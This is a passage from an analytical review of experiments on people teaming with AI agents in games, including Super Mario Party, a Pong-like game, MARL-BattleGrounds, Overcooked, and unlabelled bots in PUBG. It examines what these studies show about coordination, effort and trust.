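Even a win rate might have revealed little. Both teams in the finals match were mixed, and if the Arena used the same format, mixed teams won exactly half of their games however well people and agents worked together. Comparing teams with different numbers of people would have been more useful, as would checking whether the same person did better in a fifth game with the agents than in a first. Records of players' movements could also have shown whether people began to follow the agents around the map, or whether the agents ever adjusted to them.

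ONE Esports took the number of cooperative games as a sign that human-AI partnerships have potential. The number does show that people wanted to try the mode, and they averaged at least 1.9 games each. But the event lasted only four days and offered a rare chance to play beside a famous system. OpenAI listed "true human-AI cooperation" as one thing it might work on next. Researchers working on Honor of Kings, another MOBA, later trained agents specifically for human partners.

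### The match proposed for Grok

A newer proposal would put an AI against professionals in League of Legends, with tighter limits on sight and speed. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, suggested that Grok 5 play the best human team in 2026. *TLoL* (miscellaneousstuff, 2025) reproduces his post, under which Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, see no more than a person with 20/20 vision could, and react and click no faster than a human. The professional team T1 replied, "We are ready, R U?" (TweakTown, *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok*).

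Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reported that the date, conditions and players for the match were still unknown. By early December 2026, there was no sign that it had taken place.

The proposed limits address real complaints about OpenAI Five. The system received information as data from the game and could take in everything visible to its team at once, whereas a person has to click around the map. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person in a laboratory test. Musk's post gives no figure for Grok, and "human" is ambiguous. Sheep Esports took it to mean average human ability, which would presumably make Grok slower than many professionals.

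These limits would make it harder to attribute a Grok victory to eyesight or reflexes. The victory would still be weak evidence of how easily people could learn to beat Grok, because a single match would not give T1 the repeated attempts that the ten-win team had in the Arena. Nobody has proposed having a person play on Grok's team.

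## Replacing one human teammate: Super Mario Party and Pong

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, a laboratory experiment using a party game on the Nintendo Switch, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) gave teams time to settle in and then replaced one member with an AI. The researchers could therefore compare how people played beside an AI with how they played beside another human, which neither the Quake III tournament nor the Dota 2 event did. Team performance fell, even though the AI was better at the game than almost everyone who took part.

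The game was Dash and Dine, part of Super Mario Party. Four characters share one kitchen and have a minute to fetch the ingredients for a recipe. In a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review, Kogut said that each participant first played four rounds alone. They collected an average of 6.4 ingredients a round, while the game's built-in AI collected 7.5. Only 3 per cent of people did better than the AI.

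The researchers then formed 110 two-person teams and put two teams at a time in front of one television. Players had to work with their partner and avoid bumping into the other pair. Every team played 12 rounds.

*Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019) describes how each group of four players would be randomly assigned to one of three conditions for the rounds after the sixth. An AI would replace one player in a third of the groups, a new person would replace one player in another third, and the rest would continue unchanged. If the researchers kept to those proportions, only about 18 groups received an AI, so the results for any single round are imprecise.

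Some groups were also to keep the same partners for the first six rounds, while others swapped every round. The researchers expected fixed partners to develop unspoken routines and the others to need to talk more. In a July 2019 draft, Perkowski and colleagues predicted that an AI teammate would lower performance in both kinds of group, but more in those that relied on routines.

Hiding the AI would have been almost impossible because the players shared a room and a screen. They would have noticed that one person had stopped playing while that person's character carried on. The plan also included a closing questionnaire about attitudes to AI. People may therefore have reacted to the idea of an AI teammate as well as to how it moved.

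### Three ingredients in six rounds

In their first round together, mixed teams collected 8 per cent fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap was half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Harvard Business Review puts the average loss at three ingredients, which must be the total for all six rounds. Two average people would collect about 13 a round if each did as well as they had alone, and losing 8 per cent of that once and 4 per cent four times comes to about three.

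A loss of roughly 4 per cent over six minutes of play is small, but the AI should have produced a gain. Replacing an average person with the AI should have raised a pair's total from 12.8 to 13.9 ingredients, or about 9 per cent, although crowding in the kitchen would probably have reduced this gain. By the final round the mixed teams had made up the loss, but they still had no advantage from having a better player.

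In Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), Dell'Acqua suggested that the mixed teams' scores might eventually have risen higher if the trend had continued. That is possible, but the experiment ended just as these teams caught up.

### The people who stayed

The remaining human teammates also each collected less, according to Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches. They bumped into other characters more often and were worse at anticipating one another's movements.

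A person's own score is an unreliable measure of effort in this game. Someone may collect fewer ingredients because they have stopped trying, because they keep colliding with the AI, or because the AI gets there first, which would lower their score without lowering the team's. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that individual effort fell, but they planned to measure effort with a questionnaire, and how much people enjoyed playing may affect how hard they say they tried. Although the researchers paid bonuses for good team results, 84 per cent of respondents preferred to play with their human teammates.

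A strong AI may make people try less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people gain less from staying attentive as an AI improves, so a very good AI can produce worse joint results than a mediocre one. He tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the capable AI in that study concealed a weakness caused by people relying on it too much. But unlike a recruiter, who can leave a decision to an AI, a Mario player who stands still gets in the other players' way.

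The neighbouring teams' decline is harder to explain by reduced effort. When an AI joined one pair, the all-human pair in the same kitchen also did worse in the next round, and its losses accounted for half of the group's total decline. Those two people still had each other as partners, but one of the characters they had learned to steer around now moved differently.

Any newcomer might disrupt a team, and the 8 per cent figure can't separate that effect from the effect of the AI because it comes from a comparison with teams that had no newcomer. An earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI* confirms that new people joined some groups, and Dell'Acqua told Dropbox that a new human teammate inevitably causes some disruption too. Kogut replied that only an AI spread the disruption to the neighbouring pair. This is decent evidence that the AI had an effect that a human newcomer didn't, but it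 doesn't show how much of the mixed teams' own loss came from simply having someone new.

Skill made a large difference. The weaker a team's players were, the more its performance fell with an AI teammate, while highly skilled teams collected slightly more than before. Based on individual ability alone, we would expect the opposite, because a strong AI improves more on a weak player than on a skilled one. Columbia Business School attributes the skilled teams' results to their routines. Another possible explanation is that skilled players need less attention to control their own characters and so have more to spare for an unfamiliar teammate.

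### Equal skill in a game like Pong

The fall in performance in the Mario experiment is striking because the AI was much better than the people. But that skill gap also makes the cause harder to find, since a very fast partner may discourage a person or leave them less to do. *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams* (Bennett, Hedley and colleagues, 2023) compared human pairs with human-AI pairs in a game that avoids some of these problems. According to the University of Newcastle's *The best team player*, the researchers matched the AI's skill to that of the human players.

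Their game, Team Spirit, resembles the arcade game Pong. Two players slide paddles sideways to bounce back falling balls. The paddles pass through each other, so partners can't collide as they do in the Mario kitchen, and they can't send messages. After excluding people who played poorly, the researchers had data from 63 human pairs and 288 people who played with a machine. They used three machine partners, one trained by trial and error and two designed around ideal play, but it made no difference which one a person played with.

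Everyone played 36 rounds of 45 seconds under three sets of instructions. In "separate" rounds, half the balls matched each player's colour and players could hit only their own. In "collaborative" rounds, either player could hit any ball, and every hit added to a shared score. In "competitive" rounds, either player could also hit any ball, but each tried to outscore the other.

The separate rounds provide a benchmark for teamwork. Hedley, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams*, define a pair's capacity as

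*C* = *p*(A) × *p*(B) − *p*(AB)

Here *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the shares of balls that the two players miss in separate rounds, and *p*(AB) is the share that gets past both when either can hit any ball. Suppose each misses 20 per cent alone. If both went for every ball, did as well as before and had no effect on each other, 4 per cent would get past them. If 10 per cent actually get past, *C* is −0.06.

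Human and mixed pairs both scored below zero, whether collaborating or competing. Bennett and colleagues call this a cost of working in a group, but a pair can score below zero without coordinating badly. In separate rounds, each player looks after only half the balls. If two players divide the screen down the middle and each catches 80 per cent of the balls on their side, they miss 20 per cent between them. Their *C* is 0.04 − 0.20, or −0.16, even though dividing the screen is sensible. The difference between human and mixed pairs is therefore more informative than their distance from zero.

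That comparison is fair only if the partners are about equally skilled. Players who each miss 40 per cent, but divide the screen as neatly as the better players, get 0.16 − 0.40, or −0.24. They score lower even though they coordinate just as well. Matching the skill of the human and machine partners prevents this, so any difference between the two types of team has to come from how the partners play together or from people trying less hard beside a machine.

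Human pairs did better than mixed pairs. They were also younger, averaging 35 against 42, which may matter in a game of quick reactions. But the paddle movements suggest that coordination was at least part of the reason. Hedley and colleagues looked for short periods when the two paddles moved almost exactly in step, because paddles that move together tend to chase the same ball and leave the same gap. This happened more in mixed pairs than in human pairs, except when there was only one ball per player.

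### Collaborating and competing

Human pairs handled the balls more efficiently when they collaborated than when they competed. The university called this surprising, though Bennett and colleagues had predicted it. The advantage of collaborating was smaller with a machine partner.

Hedley and colleagues' measurements of the distance between paddles offer a likely reason. When asked to collaborate, human partners moved apart by an extra 12 per cent of the screen's width, as if each had taken a side, and they moved in step less often. In mixed pairs, the distance grew by only 3 per cent, and the players moved in step as often as when competing.

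Some of this may be because the machine played the same way whatever the instructions. Only one of the two paddles could then respond to them, and the distance should have grown by about 6 per cent instead of 12. In mixed pairs it grew by only half of the expected 6 per cent. The people may have tried to get each player to keep to one side and given up when the machine kept crossing over, or they may never have tried.

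### When the AI takes a bigger share

How much a teammate leaves for people to do can also affect their performance. In *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2023) varied how much influence an AI teammate had over the team's shared resources. People's own performance improved when the AI's influence shrank over time, but stopped improving when it grew.

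Flathmann and colleagues see this as a way to encourage people, and it may be. But a person's score depends on opportunity as well as effort. Suppose a team can collect 100 items and a person picks up half of whatever the AI leaves. If the AI's share falls from 60 items to 40, the person's score rises from 20 to 30 without any extra effort or skill. To find out whether people had improved, researchers could test them afterwards with the same resources available to everyone.

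The experiment also found that a highly influential AI made the work feel more mentally demanding. If people had been relaxing while the AI did the job, they would presumably have found the task easier. They may have been working hard to keep up with what the AI was doing to the resources. Flathmann and McNeese report in *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* that, in an experiment with 60 people, humans actively adapted to AI teammates, even when those teammates changed.

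None of this consistently determined whether people accepted the AI. In interviews and comments, acceptance depended on whether the AI used its influence to help people with their own goals, which are not always the team's. A player who wants to score may welcome an AI that gives them a chance to score instead of taking a sure point itself, even though the team does slightly worse.

### Less talk beside "Alice"

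The Pong players could not talk, and the Mario findings include few details of what players said. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) recorded speech in teams of three who steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One player controlled thrust, another turned the craft left and right, and the third tilted it up and down, each with only a partial view.

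Ten teams consisted of three ordinary participants. In twelve others, two participants flew with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI that could understand and talk to them. Although Alice was actually an experimenter who knew the task well, the teams without Alice passed through more rings. The gap was negligible on easy courses but clear on harder ones.

Teams with Alice talked less often and for less time than all-human teams. On harder courses, the all-human teams talked slightly more, while the teams with Alice talked less. Alice itself accounted for part of the overall difference. When Qin and colleagues broke the figures down by role, only the thrust pilot, the role Alice played, clearly spoke less often. The two human teammates did seem to speak for less time, although the evidence is firm for only one of them.

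This loss of communication looks more like a symptom of whatever went wrong than a cause of the worse results, though Qin and colleagues suggest it contributed to them. In some trials they banned speech, and the all-human teams were ahead by about as convincing a margin as when everyone could talk freely. Neither type of team did noticeably better when it could talk.

The people who flew with Alice also worked their controls more than people in all-human teams, although Alice was no more active than a human thrust pilot. Their pupils were wider too, a common sign of arousal. Qin and colleagues interpret the extra control actions as people overcompensating for faults they perceived in the AI. In a craft with three pilots, each correction can force the other two to make corrections as well.

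The study's design does not allow all of this to be attributed to the label, even though a human was at the controls throughout. The researchers ran the all-human teams first and the teams with Alice afterwards, with different participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Alice was also an expert who had practised behaving consistently from trial to trial, while the thrust pilots in the other teams were beginners learning alongside their partners. A teammate who never changes may be harder to fit in with than one who makes mistakes and adjusts. Experiments that vary only the label address this problem more directly.

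### Lost coordination, lower effort or distraction

A team might do worse after an AI joins for three main reasons. The team may lose coordination because habits that worked with the old partner don't work with the new one. People may try less hard because they dislike the AI or rely on it. Or the AI may distract players while it is new, because they watch it instead of focusing on the game.

Lost coordination is the best-supported explanation. It accounts for the collisions in the Mario kitchen, the neighbouring team's losses and the paddles that moved in step. It also fits the recovery, since players can learn a new partner's habits in a few rounds.

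The evidence that people put in less effort with an AI teammate is mixed. Mario players reported trying less, but Alice's teammates pressed more buttons. Both findings could be true, since people have a reason to slack off when a strong AI can make up for an idle player, and a reason to do too much when the craft crashes if any of its three pilots does nothing.

Novelty could explain why the Mario losses vanished within six rounds and why they were worst for weak players, who had the least attention to spare. But novelty should have hurt Alice's teams most in the first of their three sessions, when there was no clear gap between them and the all-human teams. The gap was large in the second and third sessions, by which time people had come to trust Alice more. All-human teams seem to have learned more from flying together.

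The existing experiments each changed several things at once, so no amount of reanalysis is likely to settle the matter. A better design would combine the Mario experiment's replacement with the Pong study's equal skill. Pairs of people would play Team Spirit for a while, and then a machine as good as the departing player would take over one paddle. The researchers would vary three things independently, which makes eight versions of the experiment:

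1. **The machine's habits.** In half the pairs, the machine keeps to the side of the screen that the old partner covered. In the other half, it follows habits of its own. If lost coordination is to blame, the first machine should do much less damage.
2. **The bonus.** Half the pairs earn considerably more for a good team score. This should shrink the loss if people have been holding back, but it won't tell them where the machine is about to go.
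3. **Earlier experience with machines.** Half the people have already played with several machines whose habits differ from the new one's. They would be used to having a machine as a partner without knowing how this one plays, so any benefit would point to novelty.

The experiment would need two more groups, one in which the pair stays together and one in which an equally skilled person takes over the paddle. Without the second group, critics could object that any newcomer might have had the same effect, as they could with the Mario figures. Bennett and colleagues recruited more than 400 people online at £5 each, so even ten groups would be affordable.

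## Coordinating without talking: an expert among agents in MARL-BattleGrounds

Partners in the Mario kitchen and in Team Spirit mostly had to keep out of each other's way. In a five-a-side fight, teammates also have to strike at the same moment, which is hard to arrange without speaking. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy (2026) measured this timing in a game they built for testing AI teams. They also had an expert play three games against their best agents and three alongside them. The expert's mixed team won two of its three games, but the researchers concluded that the partnership had failed.

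Two teams of five fight in a small arena. A kill is worth one point, or two if the victim dies near its own team's starting end, and the first team to 20 points wins. Play advances in ticks, and in each tick all ten characters choose moves that take effect together. The Mage deals the most damage but dies easily, the Warrior absorbs damage, the Hunter slows enemies, the Rogue makes sudden attacks, and the Priest can only heal. Each character has one powerful ability, its Ultimate, which takes 30 ticks to recharge.

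### What a "go" is

In a "go", a team uses its major abilities together to force a kill. Suppose the target is the enemy Mage, who has 80 health. The Warrior's Ultimate, Charge, does 20 damage and briefly stuns the target. The Rogue's Ultimate does 36. The attacking team's own Mage has an Ultimate called Burst, which raises the damage of its ordinary attack from 13 to 19.5 for a few ticks. Charge, the Rogue's Ultimate and two boosted attacks do 95 damage in total, ignoring some bonuses and protections, and they could all land within two ticks. If the same hits landed one at a time over 20 ticks, the enemy Priest, who restores 8 health with each ordinary heal, could heal most of the damage between them.

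An Ultimate is therefore much more valuable when used together with others. Players who cannot talk have to judge from each other's movements whether a coordinated attack is about to start.

### Testing for joint attacks

Teammates' Ultimates can coincide by chance surprisingly often. The expert controlled all five characters in the three games against the agents and used 63 Ultimates over a total of 551 ticks. If the timing were random, an average of about 0.8 Ultimates from teammates would fall within four ticks of any given Ultimate. The chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − *e*^(−0.8), or roughly 55 per cent.

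Hawili and colleagues estimated the chance level more carefully. They shifted all of a character's Ultimates in a game by the same random number of ticks, chosen separately for each character, and counted again. This preserves the spacing between a character's own Ultimates but removes any link to the timing of its teammates'. Over 2,000 repetitions, about 60 per cent of Ultimates fell within four ticks of a teammate's.

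| | Expert controlling all five | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimates within four ticks of a teammate's | 56 of 63 (89%) | 38 of 67 (57%) |
| Ultimates used on the first tick they were ready | 16 of 63 (25%) | 34 of 67 (51%) |
| Bursts used with an enemy in the Mage's reach | 14 of 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Bursts within four ticks of the Warrior's Charge | 15 of 15 | 3 of 16 |

None of the 2,000 shifted versions reached the expert's 89 per cent. The agents' 57 per cent was no better than chance, since 77 per cent of the shifted versions matched or exceeded it. The expert won all three games, 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1, against agents that had won the benchmark's first tournament.

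The expert saved abilities until they could be used together, while the agents used half of theirs as soon as possible. Each agent ran its own copy of a shared network, so a coordinated attack would have required five separate decisions to coincide.

A team can attack together more often than chance without planning to, because everyone tends to use their best abilities when a fight breaks out, and the random shifting used to estimate chance removes that effect too. But the expert paired every Burst with a Charge, which looks deliberate. Agents whose rate was at chance may still have coordinated in other ways. Among the nine AI teams in the tournament, the stronger ones stood closer together, so that their protective effects reached one another, and their Priests wasted less healing. How often teammates attacked at the same time was unrelated to a team's strength.

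The 89 per cent also doesn't measure human teamwork, because one person made all five decisions. Five people forbidden to speak would face much the same problem as the agents, and they would not normally have the expert's unlimited time to think before each move. The expert's play is useful as an example of well-timed joint attacks in this game.

### One expert beside four agents

In the other three games, the expert played only the Mage. Four of the tournament-winning agents controlled the rest of the team, and the opponents were the agents that had come second. The mixed team had 45 kills and 36 deaths. Its margin in each game was within the range that the winning agents had achieved without the expert against the same opponents.

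The expert's questionnaire answers were much less favorable than these results. On a scale from 1 to 7, the expert gave the lowest possible rating for fluency, trust and predictability, and the highest for their own share of the work. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their workload at 57.5 when playing with the agents and 22.5 when playing against them. Controlling one character in a mixed team was apparently more demanding than controlling five alone. However, the games against the agents were easy wins, which may have made them feel less demanding.

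Hawili and colleagues judged the partnership a failure because of these ratings. The expert gave a 5 for adapting to the team and a 1 for the team adapting in return, but the researchers don't describe how the expert adapted. It may have meant following the agents around, saving Burst for a likely attack or giving up on joint attacks.

A separate test with AI substitutes supports the complaint that the agents did not adapt. The researchers replaced one of the winning agents with another team's agent for the same character. Of 25 trained substitutes, 24 made the team worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. The remaining four agents kept to their usual positions, and the Priest generally looked after the substitute less well than it had looked after the original agent.

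Skilled agents did not always make good substitutes. Agents from the second-placed team were among the worst, even though that team kept the tightest formation in the tournament. They stayed close to agents from their own team but strayed from the winning agents, and teams tended to lose more points the further a substitute stood from its teammates.

The expert may have had a similar problem with Burst. The winning agents had trained only with copies of themselves. In the games against the expert, their own Mage never used Burst within reach of an enemy. If it usually played that way, its teammates had little chance to learn to follow up a well-aimed Burst.

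The expert probably contributed at least as much as the agents' own Mage. With a teammate that acted at random, the team did roughly 8 to 13 points worse per game, so four good agents could not easily make up for a useless fifth. But the margins with the expert stayed within the normal range, although a player who could beat these agents by 12 to 20 points might have been expected to improve their team noticeably. The expert's skill plausibly made up for poor coordination, but three games are too few to establish this. Even a team that normally won 30 per cent of its games would win at least two out of three about one time in five.

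All of this evidence comes from six games played by one person, the project's lead developer, who had designed the game and had more than 20 years of experience with similar ones. A designer knows which combinations the agents are missing and may find their play more frustrating than a newcomer would. A less skilled player might be glad to let the agents lead.

### Silent teams of two and three cooks

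Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested silent coordination with more people. They trained an Overcooked agent to steer its partners towards ways of working that had succeeded before, then compared it with two earlier agents, MEP and GAMMA, whose training relied mainly on a wide variety of partners.

Training had three stages:

1. **Building a set of teams.** The researchers trained five AI teams to play differently from one another. They also rewarded each agent for actions that made a useful response from a teammate more likely. Suppose a teammate has a 20 per cent chance of making such a response within four steps, and putting an onion on the shared counter raises this to 50 per cent. The agent then earns 0.3 for its influence on that teammate.
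2. **Recognising how a team plays.** A second network learned to look at the last 20 steps of play and estimate how closely they resembled each of the five teams.
3. **Steering.** The final agent earned a bonus when play came to resemble the better teams. If one team has a quality score of 1 and another 0.2, a game that resembles both equally scores 0.6. Moving to a 75 per cent resemblance to the better team raises this to 0.8, and the agent earns a bonus in proportion to the gain.

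When the researchers instead rewarded agents directly for handing items to each other, the average score in one three-agent kitchen fell from 105 to 48, apparently because some agents passed items back and forth without making soup. The influence reward avoids this problem. Rewarding handovers directly is therefore a poor choice, even though they are a helpful sign of teamwork in the analysis by Biswas and colleagues.

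Of the 30 participants, ten played alone with an AI, and the other 20 played in pairs with an AI as the third cook. Everyone played in three kitchens with all three agents, in games of 400 steps. The game waited for every player before each step, so the AI could not gain an advantage from speed. The researchers banned speech but did not control glances and gestures.

The new agent did clearly better in four of twelve comparisons. In the two-player Pipeline kitchen, where players have to pass ingredients along a chain, teams averaged 251 points with it, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In the three-player Forced Coordination kitchen, they averaged 479 with it, 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. Sheng and Paleja corrected for the two comparisons in each kitchen, but not for all twelve. If they had, only the lead over GAMMA in the Pipeline kitchen would have remained clear. That result is solid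 for such a small group, since the reported p-value implies that all ten people scored higher with the new agent.

After playing in all three kitchens with an agent, people rated their teammates on fluency, trust, satisfaction and how evenly the team had shared the work. The researchers show the averages only in a chart and describe the new agent's ratings as generally favourable compared with the other two agents' ratings. In the three-player teams, people still trusted their human teammate more than any of the AIs.

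Higher scores therefore did not close the gap in trust, which supports the lesson from the lone expert. But part of the gap may have come from knowing which teammate was human, and most pairs sat in the same room, where a glance could help. We also cannot tell how much silence hurt these teams, because none played with speech allowed.

### Does a more human-like partner help?

If people struggle to follow agents with unfamiliar habits, giving the agents human habits might help. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) varied how an AI partner in a herding game chose its targets while keeping its movement the same.

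A student and an agent each walked around a field and drove three to five cows into a circle at its centre. The cows moved away from anyone who came within 10 metres. The researchers analysed 62 students, who each worked with one of three agents:

- **Handwritten rules (22 students).** This agent followed rules based on how people herd. It went for the cow at the smallest angle around the circle from its own position, and if two cows were nearly in line, it started with the farther one and collected the other on the way.
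- **Human-sensitive training (20 students).** This agent learned by playing beside the handwritten one, which stood in for a person.
- **Self-play (20 students).** This agent learned beside other agents trained in the same way.

The researchers compared each player's choices and routes with those of human pairs who had played the same rounds. The handwritten agent was the most human-like, followed by the human-sensitive agent and then the self-play agent. That order is unsurprising, because the handwritten agent's rules came from watching people.

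The effect on the students was much weaker. Their routes were about equally typical whichever agent they worked with. Their choices differed only in rounds with five cows, where students working with the human-sensitive agent chose less typically than those working with the handwritten one. Students working with the self-play agent, which played least like a person, showed no clear difference from either group. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues speculate that people may have compensated for the self-play agent's odd choices and left more decisions to the human-sensitive one.

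The experiment is a good test of whether agents behave like people, but it provides little evidence about whether they make good teammates. The results do not include how quickly the teams finished or what the students thought of their partners. Students may choose typical targets because their partner is easy to work with or because they are ignoring it.

### When movement reveals intent

An agent's movement is easiest to read when the agent has few options and the movement soon rules some of them out. The herding agents all walked to a spot behind a cow before driving it, which gave their partners an early clue about their choice. In MARL-BattleGrounds, a Warrior walking forward might be about to charge any of several enemies, or might not charge.

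Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, measured how early an outcome becomes clear. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross a junction first. They can communicate only by changing speed. At each moment, a network trained on human games estimated the chances of three outcomes: the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first, or they collide. The researchers turned these chances into a measure of uncertainty,

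*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the uncertainty, *H*, is about 1.58. If one has a 90 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent each, it is about 0.57. In the best of the 3,456 games between people, one player kept a steady speed while the other accelerated, and uncertainty fell quickly. In games that ended in a collision, uncertainty stayed high until late in the game.

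The researchers then instructed a language model to make the outcome clear early, to yield when the other player claimed priority and go first when the other player yielded, and to consider who was better placed to go first. A smaller model, fast enough for live play, learned to copy its decisions. People paired with this agent scored 43 per cent more than pairs of people and nearly four times as much as people paired with an agent given only the rules. Legibility probably accounts for only part of this improvement, since people scored just 12 per cent more with the new agent than with one instructed mainly to avoid collisions.

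Clear movement also helps only if the agent means something by it. *The Convention Gap* (Moradi Pari, 2026) compared how people played Hanabi with three agents, two of which chose hints by reasoning about intent. Based on the literal hints alone, about 40 per cent of people's plays should have failed with each agent. Only 14 per cent failed with one of the agents that reasoned about intent, compared with 34 per cent with the agent that did not. Looking for a meaning beyond the literal hint could help people only when the agent had intended one.

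The same may be true of a Burst or a Charge. An agent that uses its Ultimate as soon as it recharges gives its teammates little to interpret. Robotics researchers call behaviour "legible" when it helps an observer work out what the robot intends. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) points out that most work on legibility concerns one agent and one person. In a team of five, a movement that is clear to one teammate may be out of another's sight. Players may then need explicit signals, such as the fixed commands researchers have tried in Honor of Kings.

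Legible behaviour can make a partnership feel better too. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot that shared control with users moved in ways meant to show what it thought they wanted. Users who felt they understood the robot better also tended to rate the collaboration more highly, with a correlation of 0.93. However, users who simply liked the robot might have rated both highly.

### When winning hides failed teamwork

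The expert may have won by making up for what the AI teammates failed to do, as a person could in the Overcooked kitchen where one cook could manage alone. Comparing the mixed team's margins with those of an all-AI team cannot rule this out, because the expert's better play as the Mage could have offset worse coordination.

The replays could help settle the question. Hawili and colleagues report the timing test only for the games where the expert controlled every character. Running it on the other three games could show how often the agents' Warrior charged within four ticks of the expert's Burst, and whether this was more often than chance. It could also show who was adapting. If the expert had learned to wait for the Warrior, the two abilities would coincide more often in the third game than in the first, and the Burst would usually come just after the Charge.

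## Unlabelled AI opponents in PUBG: Battlegrounds

On 20 May 2020, PUBG Corporation began adding bots to ordinary PC matches of PUBG: Battlegrounds, its 2017 battle royale. The company said that many newer players were dying early without a kill, and often without hurting anyone. According to the patch notes, reproduced in TheSixthAxis' *PUBG PC Update 7.2 adds bots and ranked play* (2020), more skilled players would face fewer bots, and bots would not be teammates. These bots are separate from PUBG Ally, the game's later AI teammate, which talks.

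Players knew that some opponents were bots, but the game did not mark which ones. In *Interlopers or Catalysts?* (Information Systems Research, 2026), Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu used the change to study how such opponents affect how much people play, and with whom. They followed people for months in a game those people had chosen to play, which the laboratory experiments could not do.

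### Who met the bots

The researchers had records of 3,798 PC players over 36 weeks, from December 2019 to early August 2020. They grouped the players by the matches they played after the update. Players in the AI group played only matches with bots after their first such match, and those in the comparison group played only matches without bots.

The main method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed. Suppose the AI group goes from 3 minutes of play a week to 6, while the comparison group goes from 2 to 2.5. The estimated effect of the bots is then 3 − 0.5, or 2.5 minutes. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between people and of anything that affects everyone in the same week, such as a lockdown. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the bots.

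That is doubtful here, because nobody assigned players to the groups. Someone who plays a lot is more likely to run into bots, and someone who quits never will. The same update also introduced Ranked, a stricter mode without bots, so the comparison group may have played less because of Ranked's pressure. One player interviewed for the study's *Online Appendices* complained more about Ranked than about human opponents. The player was wary of taking friends into matches without bots because everyone's performance "really matters for the team's rank".

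To try to address this, the researchers matched people with similar histories. The AI group had previously played about a third more than the comparison group, 3.1 minutes a week against 2.3. Matching removed this gap but barely changed the estimated effect. The share of matches people played with friends also followed the same trend in both groups for the eight weeks before a person's first match with bots. It then jumped by 34 percentage points in the week of that match and stayed 8 to 11 points higher over the next eight weeks.

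The method itself produces some of that jump, because everyone by definition played in the week of their first match with bots. People probably didn't play at all in most weeks, since match length is recorded for only 37 per cent of weeks. Anyone who came back in June or July had probably been idle just before, which makes the starting point look low. The later weeks are better evidence, although people who play one week are also more likely to play the next.

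The appendices also estimate that, to explain the extra playing time, a hidden cause would have to raise a person's odds of being in the AI group by a factor of about 1.8 compared with an otherwise similar person. The researchers take this as ruling out hidden causes, which seems too confident, because planning to play a lot that summer could easily raise the odds that much.

### How much more people played

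According to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it*, people who met bots spent 49.3 per cent more time in the game each week and played 16.7 per cent more matches. They also spent 27.7 per cent more time playing with friends and played 8.8 per cent more matches with them.

These percentages should not be taken literally. They closely match coefficients that the appendices report for models using logarithms, apparently after adding 1 because zero has no logarithm. On that scale, the size of an effect depends on the unit of time. An increase from no play to 3 minutes is ln 4, or about 1.39, when measured in minutes, but ln 1.05, or about 0.05, when measured in hours.

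The researchers acknowledge this problem and also ran a model that can handle zeros directly. It estimates a 78 per cent increase in matches, instead of 17, and an 83 per cent increase in matches with friends, instead of 9. The effect was about 2.5 extra minutes of play a week, 1.5 of them with friends, and one extra match every four weeks. For people who had averaged about 3 minutes a week, that is a large proportional increase but still very little play. Every version of the analysis shows an increase, so the increase itself is much more credible than the 50 per cent figure.

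The evidence that people became more sociable is weaker. The researchers had no lists of friends, so they treated people who teamed up repeatedly as friends. The share of matches played with friends did rise, and George Mason University describes the social effect as more than a by-product of playing more. But the analysis includes weeks in which people did not play, and presumably counts their share in those weeks as zero. Someone who always plays half their matches with friends would then see their average share rise from 15 to 25 per cent just by going from playing in 30 per cent of weeks to playing in 50 per cent.

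### Novices and people who teamed with strangers

The bots were meant for novices, but experienced players also played more after the update. When the researchers split players by their kills per match before the update, the coefficient for playing time was 0.55 for the weaker half and 0.42 for the stronger half. The coefficient was also larger for weaker players when the researchers judged skill by the difficulty of players' earlier matches.

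Yang argues that experienced players benefit because novices stay long enough to become better opponents. This could happen over time, but the data end only eleven weeks after the update. Experienced players may simply have enjoyed getting more kills.

People who had preferred random teammates shifted more towards playing with friends. Their share of matches with friends rose by about 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for everyone else, though they also had more room to increase it.

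### How a win might build confidence

Yang, Wang and Qiu propose that the bots worked by changing how people saw themselves:

1. Bots are weaker than most people, so players win more fights.
2. A player cannot tell whether a defeated opponent was human, and takes the win as a sign of their own skill.
3. The player becomes more confident of doing well, which psychologists call self-efficacy, and keeps playing.
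4. In a squad, the player also sees that they can contribute. They feel more responsible for the team and become more willing to play with friends.

The researchers also considered that players might instead attribute their wins to weak bots and lose confidence. On average, people played more, so any such discouragement was not the stronger effect.

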